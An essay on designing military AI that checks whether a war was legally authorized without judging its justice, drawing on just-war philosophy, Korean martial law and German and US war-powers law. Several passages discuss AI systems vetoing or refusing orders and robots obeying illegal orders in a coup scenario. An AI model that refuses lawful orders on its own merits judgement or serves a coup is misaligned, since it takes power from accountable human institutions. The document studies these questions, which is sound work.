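# Military AI that checks whether a war was authorized without judging whether it is just

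## What a process check asks of an order to fight

A process check tests whether an order to fight went through the steps the law requires. These steps differ by country and may include a vote of the legislature, the consent of several office-holders, or both. A military AI system with such a check would look for evidence of those steps before acting on an order, without judging whether the order was wise or the war was just. The check is a proposal for future systems, but it draws on much older questions about who may start a war and what a soldier should do with an order from someone who had no power to give it.

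Suppose a head of government orders a missile strike on an ammunition depot in a neighbouring state that the country has been at peace with. The order raises three questions. Did the bodies that must legally consent to a war authorize this one? Is the strike lawful under the rules of fighting? Is the war just?

Lawyers call the rules on how a war may be fought jus in bello, or international humanitarian law. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and must take precautions to limit that harm. Jus ad bellum is the separate body of rules on when a state may resort to war. Its core today is the UN Charter, which bans the use of force between states in Article 2(4) and preserves a right of self-defence in Article 51. Justice is a broader standard than jus ad bellum, since people can think a lawful war foolish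 or an unlawful one right. Applying either standard requires a merits judgement, meaning a view of the war itself, such as who attacked first, how grave the threat was, and whether anything short of force would have worked.

A process check covers only authorization. Given the depot order, the system would establish whether a strike of this kind needs authorization, identify whose consent is legally required and in what form, and look for evidence of each consent. It would then check whether the order falls within the scope of the authorization: against whom, where, with what forces, for what purpose and for how long. A resolution that permits ninety days of action against the neighbour's navy does not cover a strike on an inland depot in the fourth month. The result can be yes, no or, if the evidence or the law does not settle the matter, unclear. The designers must choose whether the system's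 default in unclear cases is to refuse, act or pass the question to a named human body.

Any combination of answers to the three questions is possible. Congress voted in October 2002 to authorize force against Iraq, so the 2003 invasion had legislative authorization, but many international lawyers still hold that it broke the UN Charter. The depot strike could be justified but unauthorized, if the neighbour is about to attack, the depot stands alone in a desert, and the legislature never voted. A war with a proper vote and a good cause can still include a massacre. A process check built on American law would have allowed the invasion of Iraq, while a check built on the law of any country that required a vote first would stop the depot strike. A process check would look for international approval, such as a Security Council resolution, only if the state's own law made that a precondition of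 war.

### Machines meant to refuse unlawful conduct

Existing ideas for machines that resist orders mostly concern conduct in war. In 2021, *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, by the international lawyers Grimal and Pollard, argued that future military AI should question human commands and sometimes reject them. It proposes "robot rules of engagement" in four stages. The machine first authenticates the order. It then continuously assesses whether the target is a legitimate military one, whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and whether the attackers have taken all practicable precautions. Next, it compares the order with the customs of war, the applicable treaties and national military manuals, and looks for signs that the order-giver is acting out of revenge or self-preservation. Finally, it either lets the order proceed, reassessing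 as needed, or refuses it. Refusals range from a notice that leaves the order-giver free to issue a similar order to a block on all similar orders.

Grimal and Pollard suggest that such a system aboard the USS *Vincennes* in 1988 might have detected the identification signal of Iran Air Flight 655, the airliner the cruiser shot down. That is a check on conduct, and it would have worked the same way whatever Congress had approved in the Persian Gulf.

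Grimal and Pollard's authentication stage resembles a process check, but it verifies who gave an order, not whether the war was authorized. In their nuclear example, an American president carries a personal code, the "biscuit", for use with a device that a military aide keeps close by, the "football". The code would be equally valid if Congress had voted for war, voted against it or never met. Grimal and Pollard explicitly examine their launch scenario under jus in bello and set jus ad bellum aside. An engineer could add an authorization stage to their design, but its evidence would come from parliamentary records and signatures, while the other stages depend on sensors, maps and inferences about motive.

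*Military AI* (Probasco and Jang, 2025) starts from the My Lai massacre of 16 March 1968, in which American soldiers killed between 175 and 500 Vietnamese, mostly old men, women and children. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed several times to help the villagers and confronted the lieutenant in command. Probasco and Jang imagine a drone in Thompson's place. It might recognize unarmed civilians, warn the troops by text or voice, report a commander who ignored the warning, or in the extreme case threaten to shoot. Probasco and Jang acknowledge that no such drone is possible today.

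The essay sorts military AI by how much discretion the system has over goals and how free people are to disregard it. A system with little discretion is a tool. One with wide discretion is a coach if soldiers can ignore it and an enforcer if they cannot. A process check would fit this scheme awkwardly. It would have as little discretion as a tool, because it would never weigh one military goal against another, but it would be an enforcer if no commander could override its refusal. It would also have made no difference at My Lai, where the wrong was the killing of civilians.

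A broader design, law-following AI, would refuse actions that break any law in a defined set, which could include both rules of conduct and rules of authorization.

### What a soldier may do with an unlawful order

Human soldiers already have rules about which orders to obey, and a designer might consider copying them into a machine. Maurer (2026), in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*, quotes the Manual for Courts-Martial, the rulebook for American military trials. Under the Manual, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate who disobeys does so at his or her own peril. The inference does not extend to a "patently illegal order", such as one to commit a crime. If the case comes to trial, a military judge decides whether the order was lawful, long after the soldier had to choose whether to obey.

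The duty to refuse unlawful orders is real, but its legal basis is disputed. *Refusing Unlawful Orders*, a fact sheet from the Washington watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), quotes the Defense Department's Law of War Manual, under which service members must refuse "clearly illegal orders to commit violations of the law of war". POGO says the duty is also in the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the statute that governs the armed forces. Maurer disagrees, because he finds that the code requires obedience to lawful orders but sets no criminal penalty for failing to disobey an unlawful one. His reading fits the provisions better, since those POGO cites punish disobedience of lawful commands and limit the excuse of having followed orders. A soldier who carries out a plainly criminal order can still be prosecuted for the crime itself.

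Orders that are unlawful on their face are rare, and Maurer places most troublesome orders in a grey area. That area is wide, but soldiers have little room to refuse safely within it. A soldier who refuses an order that turns out to be lawful may face a court-martial, while one who obeys an unlawful order has a defence unless he knew it was unlawful or a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known.

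An order to fight in an unauthorized war falls well within the grey area. The missile crew receives a target and a launch time, and cannot tell from either whether the legislature voted. The duty in the Law of War Manual is of little help, because going to war without that vote breaches a country's own constitutional law but does not necessarily violate the law of war. Maurer, who has advised commanders as a lawyer, names three things that make subordinates less likely to question an order: the high rank of whoever gave it, how routine the task is, and trust that the superior has taken legal advice. All three are present when a presidential order reaches the crew as an ordinary firing mission.

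A soldier who objects that Congress never voted could cite the Manual for Courts-Martial, which treats a general order as unlawful if it conflicts with the Constitution or exceeds the authority of the official who issued it. But American military courts, Grimal and Pollard report, have consistently declined to extend the duty to refuse to the decision to wage war. First Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy to Iraq in 2006 because he believed the war was unlawful. The court treated the deployment as a political question outside the competence of judges and did not let him present his preferred defence, and he eventually left the army with an "other than honorable" discharge. Watada objected to the legality of the war rather than to a missing vote, but the court's reasoning would seem to apply to both.

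Maurer has drafted an amendment that would define as unlawful any order that exceeds the constitutional authority of the person who gives it or conflicts with the powers the Constitution gives each branch of government. That would cover an order to fight in a war that needed the consent of Congress and lacked it. But this is one lawyer's proposal, and Maurer would keep the inference that orders are lawful.

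Germany gives soldiers more freedom to refuse. In 2005 its Federal Administrative Court acquitted a major who had refused to work on a NATO software project that might have supported the war in Iraq. The court considered the lawfulness of the war questionable and held that the major could ask for other duties because the German constitution protects freedom of conscience. This protection is close to the opposite of a process check, since it depends on the soldier's own sincere moral objection. It would not protect a soldier who had no moral objection to the war but doubted that anyone had authorized it.

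Senior commanders are better placed to question whether an order is lawful. In 2026 General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told graduates of the National Defense University that officers may advise on "can we do this?" and should leave "should we do this?" to civilians. Just Security's *Can We Do This?* accepts that the decision to start a war belongs to civilian leaders, but argues that whether a campaign is lawful is a "can we" question. The essay cites General John Hyten, then in charge of the American nuclear arsenal, who said in 2017 that he would tell the president if an order was illegal and then offer lawful options. Hyten had a staff of lawyers to advise him. A process check would cover authorization, one part of the "can we" question, at a point in the chain of command where nobody is currently equipped to ask about it.

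### What military AI does now

The AI that the United States used against Iran in 2026 helps users choose and strike targets, which is a different job from checking whether a war was authorized. Its main platform is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the system merges satellite images, drone video, signals intelligence and other feeds on a single map. Computer-vision models mark possible targets. The user picks one, compares the aircraft or missiles that could reach it by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Claude, Anthropic's language model, let users question the data in plain English and propose courses of action.

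The war began on 28 February 2026. CSIS reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions," Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Lyngaas also found that the law makes commanders responsible for targeting but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI. The main Pentagon policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but that clause does not mention who authorized the war.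 The policy may be changing. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth in June that a presidential memorandum of 5 June had directed a rapid update to procedures under the directive.

The campaign's best-known failure was one of conduct. On the first day, American missiles hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children; other counts are higher. The site had once belonged to a military compound, and the targeting database still listed it as one. Early reports blamed human error. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had also found too much reliance on Maven, which some staff expected to flag outdated intelligence (relayed in Hindustan Times, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying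 data. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings, and no public evidence establishes that software chose the school on its own.

None of these accounts describes a function that tests whether anyone authorized the war. CSIS lists six baseline capabilities of Maven, from target management to generative AI, and no such test is among them. The list is not exhaustive and comes from unpublished Palantir documents, so Maven could have an unlisted test, but there is no evidence of one. Two other functions are somewhat similar. According to Bloomberg's source, Palantir built tools after Minab that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for grounds to disqualify it, which is a check on how a war is fought. Maven also has a feature that tracks the rules on sharing secrets with allies and processes requests for release, so it deals with procedure and permission, but only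 for documents.

Just Security calls the conflict with Iran "legally-dubious". CSIS describes a workflow that runs from marking a target to ordering a strike, and no step in it depends on whether Just Security is right.

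## The argument for checking procedure but not merits

The proposal for a process check rejects two simpler designs for a military AI. One would decide for itself which wars deserve fighting, and the other would fight whenever its commander told it to. The argument against both has four premises:

1. The decision to go to war belongs to accountable institutions, such as an elected legislature.
2. An AI force that judged wars for itself would hold political power that nobody gave it, and copies of one model would all judge alike.
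3. An AI force that obeyed any commander would remove the check that human refusal provides.
4. A machine can test for authorization without making a merits judgement.

If all four premises hold, a military AI should refuse an order to fight that lacks the required authorization, but should not refuse an authorized order because it judges the war unjust. The argument assumes that states will build forces in which machines do much of the fighting. Someone who thinks states should not build such forces could accept every premise and still prefer human soldiers.

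### Who may decide on a war

The practical argument for Premise 1 is that an army cannot function if each of its members decides whether the war is legal, as a former American military lawyer who approved air strikes in Iraq argues in the Deccan Herald. Soldiers see only part of the intelligence, and few could say whether a statute that labels a drug gang a terrorist organization also permits an attack on it. The lawyer adds that when Congress declares war, soldiers can be assured that the country has debated the matter. But this argument does not explain why soldiers should fight if they have followed the debate closely and still have good reason to think that Congress got it wrong.

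*On Following Orders in an Unjust War*, a 2007 paper by the philosopher David Estlund, starts with a jailer whose prisoner got twenty years for embezzling $1,000. The jailer knows that anything over five years is indefensible, but the trial was fair and the court did its honest best. Estlund thinks the jailer should hold the prisoner for the full term, even though the last fifteen years wrong him. By contrast, the jailer would have no reason to carry out the verdicts of a poll in which citizens vote to jail people they dislike. Such a poll could be perfectly fair, with one vote each, including one for the defendant, but nobody in it would be trying to find out who is guilty.

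Under what Estlund calls the honest mistake standard, an unjust order can bind the person who carries it out if it comes from a legally legitimate process that makes a competent effort to avoid injustice. He extends the standard from the jailer to an executioner who knows that the condemned man is innocent, and then to a soldier. For war, democratic debate and decision take the place of the jury trial. A panel of experts might judge wars better than voters do, but people reasonably disagree about who the experts are, so no panel could justify its rule to everyone. Estlund hypothesizes that certain kinds of democratic decision-making tend to get such questions right without relying on anyone's claim to be wiser than the rest.

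Even when the procedure is good, Estlund limits a soldier's duty to obey to orders within a "range of error". An order falls outside this range if the war is not even close to a just response to the facts as the government states them, or if the government's version of the facts is not even close to a reasonable reading of the evidence. He applies this to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, using the example of a soldier with good reason to believe that Iraq was no threat. Assuming that American politics met the honest mistake standard, the soldier must still fight if the government's mistake was not too unreasonable. If he believes that the government's claims were utterly irrational or dishonest, he may refuse, and perhaps must.

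A machine could not apply this standard without judging the merits of the war. To decide whether a mistake was honest, it would have to work out whether officials believed what they told the public. To decide whether the mistake was within range, it would need its own view of the case for war. Lefkowitz (2010) likewise reads Estlund's theory as leaving individuals room to assess the justice of the wars they fight. Even the parts of the standard that sound procedural require judging how good the procedure was. Estlund's warning signs include severe limits on public debate, official deception and a political system that favours those most eager for war. He doubts that anyone could turn them into a "straightforward empirical matter".

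Estlund's standard and a process check can therefore give different answers about the same order. Suppose the legislature in the depot example votes for war because the government has shown it forged photographs of missile launchers. The order would pass a process check because the vote is real, but on Estlund's view it lacks authority because the government deceived the legislature rather than making an honest mistake. Estlund also imagines a government that, short of time, skips the approval of an international body that justice requires it to consult, when everyone knows the body would have agreed. He thinks the breach may be small enough for the order to keep its authority, but the order would fail a process check if the state's own law required that approval.

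### The people on the other side

Jeff McMahan, a leading critic of the view that soldiers may fight in any war their state orders, thinks Estlund's approach cannot work. In his view, people who have done nothing to lose their right to life, including soldiers defending their country against an unjust attack, keep that right whatever another country's parliament decides. Renzo (2018), in *Political Authority and Unjust Wars*, quotes his complaint that the alternative view presupposes "a form of moral alchemy", in which a group of people, by forming political relations among themselves, acquire a right to kill outsiders whom they would otherwise have no right to kill. McMahan adds that when soldiers are uncertain whether a war is just, the presumption should be against fighting.

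He also doubts that democracy is much of a safeguard. According to the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, he answers Estlund that the United States has carefully designed and robust democratic institutions, yet goes to war more often than any other democracy. This makes it harder to assume that a vote is good evidence of a just war. But it does not refute Estlund, because he never claimed that every democracy meets his standard, and a country may fight often because it is powerful.

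Estlund answers the charge of alchemy by challenging McMahan's view that an executioner may not kill someone she knows to be innocent, whatever the court has decided. Estlund argues that McMahan must either say that a jailer should ignore verdicts too, or explain why execution is different from imprisonment.

Renzo (2025), in *Fighting Unjust Wars*, identifies a different weakness in the analogy with the jailer. A convict lives under the authority of the court that convicted him. He has the same duty as the jailer to respect its decisions, so one can argue that he must accept the harm its honest mistakes do to him. The people of a country under attack have no such duty, because they are not subject to the attacker's institutions and had no vote on the war.

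Renzo nevertheless thinks that the order gives the soldier some reason to obey. He compares the soldier to a nurse whom a doctor tells to give a patient a pill. The nurse has a duty to do it even if the doctor has made an honest mistake, because a hospital could not run if nurses treated every instruction as advice. But a nurse with very strong evidence that the pill is lethal must not give it. A soldier's duty to obey is likewise a presumption. It arises only if the state is reasonably just and acting in good faith, and it no longer holds when the soldier is justified in believing that the war is unjust and is sufficiently confident of it. The soldier may then weigh the order against the duty not to kill innocent people, and will usually find that this duty outweighs the order.

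In *The Weight of Authority in War*, Estlund (2025) objects that this threshold depends on the soldier's confidence and ignores how terrible the mistake would be. If obeying might bring about the collapse of civilization, a soldier should surely not need extra certainty before refusing. Renzo replies that refusal can be just as catastrophic. Some wars may be necessary to prevent such a collapse, and a state could not fight them if its soldiers refused whenever they had some reason for doubt. Estlund ends up close to Renzo on the killing of innocent people. He does not think it is obviously serious enough to cancel the state's authority, at least under favourable conditions, which include the government having already considered any evidence the soldier has.

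The hardest problem for premise 1 is still that a legislature answers to its own citizens, not to the foreigners its forces bomb. The premise can still be defended if it is limited to the claim that, where the law requires a vote, the legislature has a better right to decide than a president acting alone or a machine. This claim compares possible deciders within one country and does not imply that the people under attack must accept the decision.

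### Two claims about authorization

McMahan, Renzo and Estlund are arguing about whether a proper order can make it right to fight in an unjust war. A process check does not depend on the answer, because two different claims are easy to run together:

- Missing authorization is a reason to refuse.
- Authorization makes obedience right.

A machine that followed a strict rule based on the claim about missing authorization would treat authorization as necessary for obeying, so it would never attack without it. The claim that authorization makes obedience right treats authorization as sufficient, so nothing else about the order matters. A bank that requires two signatures on a company's cheques will refuse a cheque with only one, but a cheque with both signatures may still pay for something foolish or dishonest.

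The stronger claim has a long history. McMahan's *On the Moral Equality of Combatants* opens with the soldier in Shakespeare's *Henry V* who says that if the king's cause is wrong, obedience to the king "wipes the crime of it out of us". Estlund rejects such a sweeping view, but he thinks the right kind of procedure can clear a soldier who fights in an unjust war. Someone who rejects both views can still accept that a missing vote is a reason to refuse.

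The machine would take part in an unjust war if the legislature had approved it and the army's conduct passed the machine's other checks, such as those on targets and civilian harm. Premise 2, the objection to giving machines a veto, is the proposal's reason for allowing this. Allowing it does not require treating authorization as enough to make the war right to fight. A follower of McMahan could hold that the officers who send the machine into such a war act wrongly, and still not want the machine to choose which wars the country fights.

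The rule only adds a ground for refusal, so it gives nobody a new right to kill foreigners, but it can still do harm. If the neighbour in the depot example is about to attack and the legislature cannot meet in time, a machine that requires a vote leaves the country undefended. The law may contain an exception for emergencies, but then the machine has to recognize an emergency. Commanders may also come to treat the machine's approval as proof that the war is just. They would then be relying on the stronger claim without anyone having argued for it.

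### A machine with a veto over war

If AI systems made up most of a country's fighting strength and refused to fight in wars they judged unjust, an elected government would need their agreement to go to war. No constitution gives them that role. The ethicist Shannon French, quoted in The Daily's *The moral responsibility of volunteer soldiers*, says members of the military can vote like all citizens, but after the election they "cannot mutiny against the policies of particular leaders" and stay in the service. A machine has a weaker claim to a veto than those soldiers because it is not a citizen.

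The people who trained the machine would have a large share of its power. Its standard for a just war would come from their choices about data and instructions, and possibly from someone's tampering. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, warns that a whole AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems.

Copying also changes the effect of refusals. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each have a one-in-ten chance of judging a particular war unjust and refusing to fight. If they decide independently, about 100 will refuse, and almost never fewer than 70 or more than 130. The army can fight without them, though the government has learned something about its case for war. If the soldiers are instead 1,000 copies of one model with the same one-in-ten chance, the average is still 100, but there is a 90% chance that none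 refuse and a 10% chance that all do. Both cases are idealized, because soldiers influence one another and copies with different information may reach different answers.

This revives an argument that looks weak when applied to people. Ryan (2011), in *Democratic Duty and the Moral Dilemmas of Soldiers*, argues that soldiers have a duty to fight even in unjust wars, because doing so sustains the institutions that protect everyone. Renzo replies that isolated disobedience never endangers a state, and that even widespread disobedience to law need not. But refusals by copies of one model would not be isolated, and an army whose units all stop at once is in a worse position than a state whose citizens ignore some of its laws.

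An opponent of premise 2 could answer that the machine might judge wars better than Congress, since it could read more intelligence than any legislator, and that its veto would then save lives. Estlund's argument against rule by experts applies here. He accepts that some people judge such matters better than others, but argues that reasonable citizens will not agree on who they are. Citizens would also disagree about whether a particular model was a good judge of wars, and its veto would matter only when it disagreed with the legislature. This argument still allows the machine to report its doubts. Estlund thinks soldiers often have information that a country needs before it decides on war, and a system that noticed evidence against the official case could pass it on without refusing to fight.

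A check on procedure is a veto, as a check on merits would be, and every copy of the AI would have the same one, so a fault in it could ground the whole force. But it is easier to defend because elected officials can satisfy it. If the AI refuses because there was no vote, the government can ask the legislature to hold one. If it refuses because it judges the war unjust, the government has to persuade, retrain or replace it, and if the government can easily do any of these, the veto does little to constrain it.

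### What human refusal is worth

Even dictators need other people to carry out their orders. Forethought argues that advanced AI could end this dependence by letting a leader replace soldiers with machines loyal to one person. In one of its scenarios, military officials facing a rival power hurry to buy robot soldiers. They have the robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first, so the robots obey some illegal orders. A leader might not need many robots, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way. Forethought says the danger depends on AI much more capable than the systems of 2025. A process check would settle the robots' priorities only for orders that lack a required authorization.

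Human refusal may be too weak a check to be worth replacing. In *(Un)lawful Orders*, Ghiotto examines a hypothetical from a dissent in *Trump v. United States*, the 2024 Supreme Court decision on presidential immunity, in which a president orders SEAL Team 6, a Navy special forces unit, to kill a political rival. In Ghiotto's version, the president first invokes the Insurrection Act, which allows the use of troops at home, and names the rival as the cause of an insurgency. By the time the order reaches the officers who must carry it out, it has a "gloss of lawfulness". They lack the training and legal tools to see past it, and they have strong incentives to obey. Ghiotto concludes that the military might lead a presidential coup instead of stopping it.

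American strikes on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean suggest that rank does not solve the problem. Congress had not authorized the strikes, according to the Deccan Herald. The admiral in charge of Southern Command, who had reportedly raised concerns, decided to step down soon after the strikes began. The command's senior lawyer apparently disapproved as well, but officials in Washington overruled the lawyer's advice.

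These examples weaken premise 3 but do not defeat it, because a check that often fails may still work when it matters most. Soldiers can also obstruct an order without openly refusing it, by carrying it out slowly. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* lists both open refusal and slow compliance among the checks that automation could remove. Its example is South Korea in 2024, where various commanders refused orders and "probably prevented a greater catastrophe".

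A process check would not replace everything lost to automation, because soldiers also refuse to fight for reasons unrelated to procedure. McMahan's *The Moral Responsibility of Volunteer Soldiers* rejects the idea that a democratic mandate makes killing permissible. The final response in the same forum, Boston Review's *Moral Wounds*, argues that civilian control does not outweigh a soldier's reason to avoid killing for unjust aims, so soldiers should be allowed to refuse particular wars. A machine with only a process check would fight every authorized war, including those that many human soldiers would have refused. Anyone who accepts premise 2 has to accept this loss or keep enough people in the force for their refusal to matter.

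### Seoul, 3 December 2024

The South Korean case involved martial law at home, not a foreign war, but the constitution sets out a procedure, and a court later ruled on how far the president had followed it. The president can declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency without asking the National Assembly first. The cabinet must deliberate beforehand, the prime minister and the responsible ministers must countersign, and the president must notify the Assembly without delay. If a majority of all members demands an end to martial law, the president must lift it.

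The night went as follows:

- Shortly before 10.30 p.m., President Yoon Suk Yeol met the prime minister and several ministers for about five minutes. He then declared martial law on live television and accused the opposition, which controlled the Assembly, of paralysing the state.
- By about 11 p.m. police were restricting entry to the Assembly. A military decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's own. Some members climbed the fence to get in, the speaker among them.
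- Shortly before midnight, helicopters began landing special forces in the Assembly grounds.
- At about 12.30 a.m., soldiers broke windows and entered the main building. Staff blocked the corridors with furniture and sprayed fire extinguishers. The soldiers carried rifles but did not fire, and they never reached the chamber.
- At about 1 a.m., all 190 members present, out of 300, voted to demand an end to martial law. The troops soon began to leave.
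- At about 4.30 a.m., Yoon announced that he would lift martial law, and the cabinet approved it.

Some officers had done less than their superiors wanted. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command later testified that his commander had ordered him to bring lawmakers out of the building. Cho also testified that he had told troops on their way there not to cross a bridge over the Han River.

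On 4 April 2025 the Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office. It found that the short meeting did not count as cabinet deliberation, since Yoon had not explained the details or let ministers give their views. The prime minister and the responsible ministers had not countersigned. Yoon had not announced when martial law would begin, where it would apply or who would command it, and he had not notified the Assembly. The Court also held that there had been no emergency of the kind the constitution requires. It partly credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively.

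At 10.30 p.m., a process check would have approved the order if it tested only whether the order came from the president and whether presidents may declare martial law. If its designers had also made countersignatures a condition of a valid declaration, it would have rejected the order, because there were none. Ministers had met, so a check that required only a record of a cabinet meeting might have accepted a meeting that the Court later rejected. The missing notice to the Assembly would not have shown at that hour whether the declaration was valid, because the president had to give notice without delay after the declaration, not in advance.

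Under martial law, the constitution allows special measures affecting certain civil liberties and the powers of the government and the courts, but it does not mention the legislature. The order to remove members from the Assembly should therefore have failed a process check that included the scope of martial law powers, even if the declaration had been flawless. That check would not have required judging whether Yoon faced a real emergency.

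After the 1 a.m. vote, the answer depends on how the designers read one clause. Under it, the president must lift martial law when the Assembly demands it, but the lifting is a separate act, and Yoon did not announce it for more than three hours. A machine that waited for his formal announcement would have treated martial law as in force until then, while one that took the vote as ending the president's authority would have stopped at once. If the designers had not chosen between these readings, the result would have been unclear and the machine would have followed its default.

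The most dangerous period was the two and a half hours before the vote. Robots with the narrow check, which required only a genuine order from the president, could have cleared the chamber before the members reached a majority, leaving no vote for a later check to take into account. A working check that covered countersignatures and scope would have stopped them. The human soldiers hesitated without either check, and Colonel Cho kept the other troops back from the bridge without having the Court's findings on countersignatures.

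### Whether a machine can tell

According to premise 4, a machine can test for authorization without judging the war. Some of the evidence from Seoul fits this well. A signature is either on the document or not, and 190 is more than half of 300. But the Court also had to decide whether five minutes of talk amounted to deliberation, which is a judgement about the quality of a procedure, though not about the merits of martial law. The emergency requirement is even harder to fit, because the constitution makes the president's power depend on the country's actual situation. Testing for an emergency would bring a machine close to judging the merits, but without that test it would check only part of the law.

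The same difficulty arises with war. The former military lawyer in the Deccan Herald asks whether anyone expects a pilot to know how the strikes on drug boats differ from Korea in 1950 or Libya in 2011, where presidents also used force without a vote in Congress. Lawyers with plenty of time still disagree about those cases, so a machine would not necessarily reach a clearer answer just because it had more time with the statutes than a pilot has. How much of the test a machine could carry out depends on what a country's law requires and how precisely its legislature writes down what it has approved.

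## Legislative authorization as something a machine could read

Germany's war-powers law contains far more that a machine could read than American law does. An engineer building a process check from either would break the law into yes-or-no questions and name the record needed to answer each one. This method doesn't work for some questions, because two competent lawyers with the same documents could still answer them differently.

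### Germany: consent with numbers attached

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, must consent before the government sends armed forces into action abroad. Under the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz* (2005), in English the Parliamentary Participation Act, the government must submit a request in good time before the deployment starts. The request must state:

- the mission
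- the area of operations
- the legal basis
- the maximum number of soldiers
- the capabilities of the forces
- the planned duration
- the expected cost and how the government will pay it

The Bundestag can accept or reject the government's request but cannot amend it. This helps a machine, because any text the Bundestag approves is the text the government submitted.

The German mandate for the Red Sea shows how such a check might work. In late 2023 the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, began attacking merchant ships, and the European Union set up a naval operation, Aspides, to protect them. On 23 February 2024 the Bundestag approved German participation with up to 700 soldiers until 28 February 2025, in waters from the Red Sea to the Persian Gulf. Suppose an automated air-defence system on a German frigate received an order in June 2024 to shoot down a drone heading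 for a tanker in the Gulf of Aden.

| Question | What the machine compares | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the Bundestag consent? | The recorded vote of 23 February 2024 | Yes, by 538 to 31, with 4 abstentions |
| Is the consent still in force? | The date of the order, the expiry date and any later revocation | Yes |
| Is the frigate inside the area? | Its position and the waters in the mandate | Yes |
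| Is the force within its ceiling? | The number of soldiers deployed and the limit of 700 | Yes, if the count is 700 or fewer |
| Does the order serve the mission? | The order and the task of protecting ships | Yes |

Only the question about the mission calls for much interpretation. Shooting down a drone as it closes on a tanker is plainly protection. Destroying a launch site on the Yemeni coast might protect more ships, but Germany presented the operation as defensive and took no part in the American and British strikes on land, so a careful designer would treat an order to destroy the site as outside the mission. A machine can also confirm that the government named a legal basis, but whether that basis supports the mission is a question of jus ad bellum.

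On 1 March 2025 the machine would have to refuse the same order unless it found a renewal. A request to extend a deployment keeps it authorized until two sitting days after members receive the request, so the machine would need the parliamentary calendar. It would also need regular updates, because the Bundestag can revoke its consent and the machine's copy of the authorization, loaded in port, may be out of date.

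For minor deployments, the Bundestag can consent without voting. The government explains why the mission is minor, and the president of the Bundestag circulates the request. Consent takes effect after seven days unless a parliamentary group or 5 per cent of members (currently 32 of 630) demand that the Bundestag take up the matter. The machine would have to confirm that no such demand was made in time, which is harder to prove than a vote but still a matter of record.

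It is less certain whether an operation needs a mandate at all. The act applies when soldiers take part in an "armed undertaking" or can be expected to. It exempts planning and preparation, as well as humanitarian help by soldiers who carry weapons only for self-defence and are not expected to end up in a fight. The frigate *Hessen* left Wilhelmshaven for the Red Sea on 8 February 2024, two weeks before the vote. Leaving port was preparation, but the ship would have needed the mandate once it came close enough to the fighting, and the act does not define how close that is.

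In 2003, as the invasion of Iraq approached, German crew members flew in NATO radar aircraft over Turkey. The German government regarded the flights as routine surveillance of allied airspace and did not ask the Bundestag to approve them. In 2008 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government should have done so, because there had been concrete grounds to expect that the flights would draw the crews into fighting. To determine that the flights needed approval, a machine on board would have had to make that forecast in 2003, contrary to the government's view.

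The act also has an emergency exception. The government may act first if the danger allows no delay, or if a public debate would endanger the lives of the people the soldiers are to rescue. It must inform the Bundestag before and during the operation and request consent without delay, and if the Bundestag refuses, the operation must end. A machine could check that the government had informed the Bundestag and filed the request, but it could not determine from a document whether the danger allowed no delay. "Without delay" also doesn't specify a number of days, so a designer who programmed a limit of, say, one week would be adding a rule that the Bundestag never passed.

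### The United States: which operations count as war

Article I of the American Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, which it last used in 1942. Since then, Congress has sometimes passed laws authorizing force against a particular enemy, and presidents have often used force without such a law. A machine could search the statute book for a declaration or an authorization in seconds. But the Constitution does not define war, so the machine could not determine from its text which operations need one.

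The Office of Legal Counsel, a part of the Justice Department whose advice the executive branch treats as binding, has developed a two-part test for when a president may use military force without authorization from Congress. According to Just Security, the operation must serve a sufficiently important national interest, and its anticipated "nature, scope, and duration" must not be extensive enough to make it a war in the constitutional sense. Administrations of both parties have used the test, according to Brookings' *Using military force in Iran*.

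The test has become easier to pass over time. Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers* traces it to a 1994 opinion, in which the office concluded that sending troops to Haiti was not war, partly because no bombardment would come first. In 2011 the office approved air strikes on Libya, partly because no ground invasion would follow. In December 2025 its lawyers cited both precedents when they assessed a plan to capture Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, even though the plan combined air strikes with ground troops.

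The planned force included more than 150 aircraft, and the lawyers expected as many as 75 anti-aircraft sites along the route. They thought that even losing the whole force would probably not cause the sustained casualties of a war in the constitutional sense, and cited the 40,934 American casualties in Vietnam for comparison. They concluded only that the president "likely could conclude" that the operation fell short of war.

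An engineer could give a machine the number of aircraft, soldiers and days, but no law or opinion sets how many of each make a war. The test also depends on the anticipated duration, so part of the evidence is a forecast by the person who wants to act. Trump first estimated that the war with Iran would last four or five weeks, according to Mediafax's *Deputații americani votează pentru retragerea trupelor SUA din confruntările cu Iranul*. A machine that used his estimate in February could have classed the war as a short operation, but it was still going on in November.

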